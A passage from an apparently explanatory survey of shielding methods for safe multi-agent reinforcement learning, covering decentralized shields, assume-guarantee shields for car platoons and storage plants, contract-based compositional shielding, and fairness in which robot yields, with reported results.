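At the crossing, the algorithm might start by allowing each robot only to wait. If it checks A first, it adds "go" to A's list, because B can only wait. It then rejects "go" for B, because both robots could then go at once. If it checks B first, B gets the right of way.

In step 3, the algorithm also checks that the agents can still work out the shield's next state. Suppose several agents each control a valve, water does not always flow through an open valve, and the agents see only the flow. If no water comes out of a valve, the other agents cannot tell whether it is shut. If the shield's next state depends on whether the valve is shut, they can no longer look up their lists, so the algorithm rejects actions that would create this ambiguity.

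The resulting lists enforce the same rule as the centralized shield. They are as permissive as possible if the centralized shield already consists of separate lists and its next state is always clear. Otherwise, the lists depend on arbitrary choices made while constructing them.

For two robots on a grid, the centralized shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions per shield state, and the decentralized one allowed 22.07. These averages include many states in which the robots are far apart, so they are a poor measure of how much the shields restrict crossings. After training, the returns with the two shields were mostly similar. The largest gap was on the Pentagon map with random starting positions, where the centralized shield reached 88.4 and the decentralized one 80.3.

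In a harder task, two particles with momentum had to swap places without colliding or drifting more than 10 units apart in either direction. The shields used only the particles' relative positions. The table shows average returns and, for agents without a shield, the number of violations in 100 test episodes.

| What the agents see | Start | Centralized | Decentralized | No shield | Violations, no shield |
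|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Fixed | 70.9 | 82.8 | 67.8 | 34.3 |
| Positions | Random | 70.8 | 80.5 | 33.2 | 115.7 |
| Positions and velocities | Fixed | 91.6 | 91.6 | 90.7 | 3.0 |
| Positions and velocities | Random | 94.6 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 2.8 |

Shielded agents had no violations, even when they could not see velocities. The shield can infer momentum because its internal state records how the positions have changed.

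Splitting the centralized shield took under 30 seconds, but the method requires computing that shield first, and its size still tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. Melcer and colleagues tested only two agents. They also report writing several versions of their environment models with subtle but serious bugs before they had an accurate one.

### Agents that see different things

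The method also requires every agent to observe the same label. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) addresses the case where agents observe different things. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) presents a way to compute shields for such agents from a description of safe behaviour written in a small formal language.

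The software first builds a global shield that gives each agent its own list of allowed actions. These lists are as large as possible while keeping every combination of the agents' allowed actions safe. Each agent then tracks every state this shield might be in, given its own observations, and takes only actions allowed in all of those states. This works like belief supports for a single agent, except that each agent is also uncertain about what the others have observed.

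Even robots that see nothing can coordinate to some extent. In one example, two blind robots have to reach their targets in a narrow grid. Their observations never change, so lists based only on the current observation cannot help. But both robots know where they started, so if the shield prescribes a fixed sequence of joint positions, each robot can follow its part by counting steps.

In tests on 4-by-4 grids with nine obstacles, robots chose at random from their lists. Without shields, two robots collided in 73% of runs and three robots in 97%. No shielded robots collided, but sometimes the shield could not guarantee any action. The table shows the results for the least restrictive shield.

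| Robots | Cells visible in each direction | Runs with no guaranteed action | Runs in which all robots reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.2% | 53.3% |

A stricter shield never ran out of actions, but it mostly kept the robots in place, and they reached their targets in at most 5.5% of these runs.

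### Assumptions and guarantees

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling give each agent its own safety rule and compute each agent's shield from only the variables that agent observes, instead of using a centralized shield. Their main example is a platoon of ten cars. An environment model drives the front car, and each of the other nine must keep a distance between 0 and 200 metres to the car ahead. Each of these nine observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them.

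If each car's shield is computed in isolation, only car 1 has one. Car 2 can't prevent car 1 from hitting it from behind. A crash stops both cars, and car 2 can then no longer control its distance to car 3. An adversarial car 1 could cause this at any time, so every state is losing for car 2.

The solution is to let car 2 assume that car 1 will not hit it, which car 1's own shield guarantees. Car 3 can then rely on the shields of cars 1 and 2, and so on to the front. The theorem requires an order like this, in which each agent relies only on agents before it. The proof follows the same order. Car 1's guarantee holds whatever the others do, which makes car 2's assumption true, so car 2's guarantee also holds.

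Without an order, this reasoning can fail. Suppose each robot's shield at the crossing is designed on the assumption that the other's shield prevents all collisions. Both shields then treat "go" as always safe and allow it, and the robots collide. Each shield is correct under its assumption, but both assumptions are false. With an order, robot A's shield makes no assumptions and only allows A to wait, so robot B's shield can rely on A waiting and allow B to go.

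The order also determines which cars lose their guarantees if one car has no shield. If a human drives car 4, cars 1 to 3 keep their guarantees because they never relied on car 4. Cars 5 to 9 lose theirs because car 4 might now hit car 5.

Separate shields take much less time to compute than a centralized one. For three cars, two of them controlled, Brorholt and colleagues stopped the centralized computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they cut the maximum distance to 50 metres, the centralized computation took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full distance, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine cars could use a copy of it.

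The agents can also learn one after another, starting with the frontmost. This order works because the shields let each car ignore the car behind and react only to the car ahead. Each agent therefore trains behind cars that already behave as they will later. If each agent has a unique optimal policy and finds it, no agent's cost can be reduced without increasing another's. The total cost may still be higher than necessary, because each car minimises only its own distance.

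The ten-car platoon was scored by the sum of all distances between cars over 100 seconds, where lower is better. Shielded cars that acted at random scored 71,871, and training the cars one after another reached 26,435 at best, about 29 metres per gap. A policy that chose actions for all cars at once barely improved on random actions. The best run of MAPPO, a standard multi-agent method, scored 16,854 without a shield, about 19 metres per gap, but its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing. Most MAPPO runs did much worse because of penalties for unsafe states.

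The second test was a chemical plant with ten connected storage units. Each unit's agent had nine actions, which gives 9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion joint actions. The rule covered only units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers and must never run dry. Unit 9 could not guarantee this unless the units feeding it also never ran dry, so Brorholt and colleagues extended the rule to every unit. Computing the shields took less than a second. Agents trained one after another reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single policy that controlled all units and 291 for MAPPO.

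### Promises that depend on each other

Engineers still have to find the local rules and an order by hand, and some teams have no natural order. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make circular assumptions sound by checking all of them together. A contract contains one promise per agent, written as an LTL safety formula. Software goes through a list of candidate contracts and tests each one:

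1. It checks that the promises together imply the rule for the whole team.
2. It combines the environment model with the automata for all the promises.
3. It runs the removal rounds of the safety game, keeping a state only if the agents can have separate lists there whose every combination leads to a state still in the region.
4. It accepts the contract if the starting state is still in the region at the end.

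An agent may now rely on another's promise because step 3 has verified that the other agent's list enforces it.

In one of six test environments, two robots hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, passes through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If the holders might walk away at any time, the runner can never enter a doorway. It can cross under a contract that requires both holders to stay until it reaches the goal.

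Contracts still allow at most two joint actions at the crossing. One possible contract has robot A always wait, another has robot B always wait, and each allows two. But the software can keep both contracts and choose between them by their results. It trains the team under one contract for a block of episodes, records the return, and then favours contracts that have done well recently or that it has rarely tried. If the team gets a higher return when A goes, the software can settle on the contract in which B waits. It changes contracts only between episodes, because a contract guarantees safety only from its own starting states.

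Adalat and colleagues prove that the best safe policy is available if some accepted contract allows it, but they do not prove that the software will find that contract. In tests where ordinary separate lists could be used, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with lists, and nearly as much as a learner that controlled all agents centrally. Adalat and colleagues also note that a stricter contract can make coordination easier to learn, which might explain why Melcer and colleagues' decentralized shield did better than the centralized one when the particles could not see velocities.

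The check covers the joint states of all agents, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents, a problem that Brorholt and colleagues avoid. The number of possible contracts adds further computation. In the largest environments, the software checked up to 12,001 contracts and accepted up to 390.

### Who has to give way

None of these methods considers fairness when deciding which robot yields. The centralized shield changes as few actions as possible, Melcer and colleagues' algorithm uses a random order, and the contract method maximises the team's return. The contract method can therefore choose a contract under which the same robot waits every time. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' penalty adds to the imbalance because it falls on the robot that the shield corrects. The main results report rewards, steps and collisions, none of which would show that one robot does all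 the waiting.

A simple remedy at the crossing is for the robots to take turns. Separate lists may depend on anything both robots know, such as the current step number, so A can have the right of way at even steps and B at odd ones. At each step the lists still allow only two joint actions, but neither robot has to wait forever.

If the engineers accept some risk, the robots could also choose at random. With a permitted risk of 1% per step, each robot may go with probability 0.1, because both then go with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Neither has a fixed right of way, but nobody moves in 81% of steps, and the risk adds up over repeated steps. Alternating is safer and faster. Adalat and colleagues leave probabilistic promises for future work. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyzes shields that reweight actions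 by their probability of being safe.
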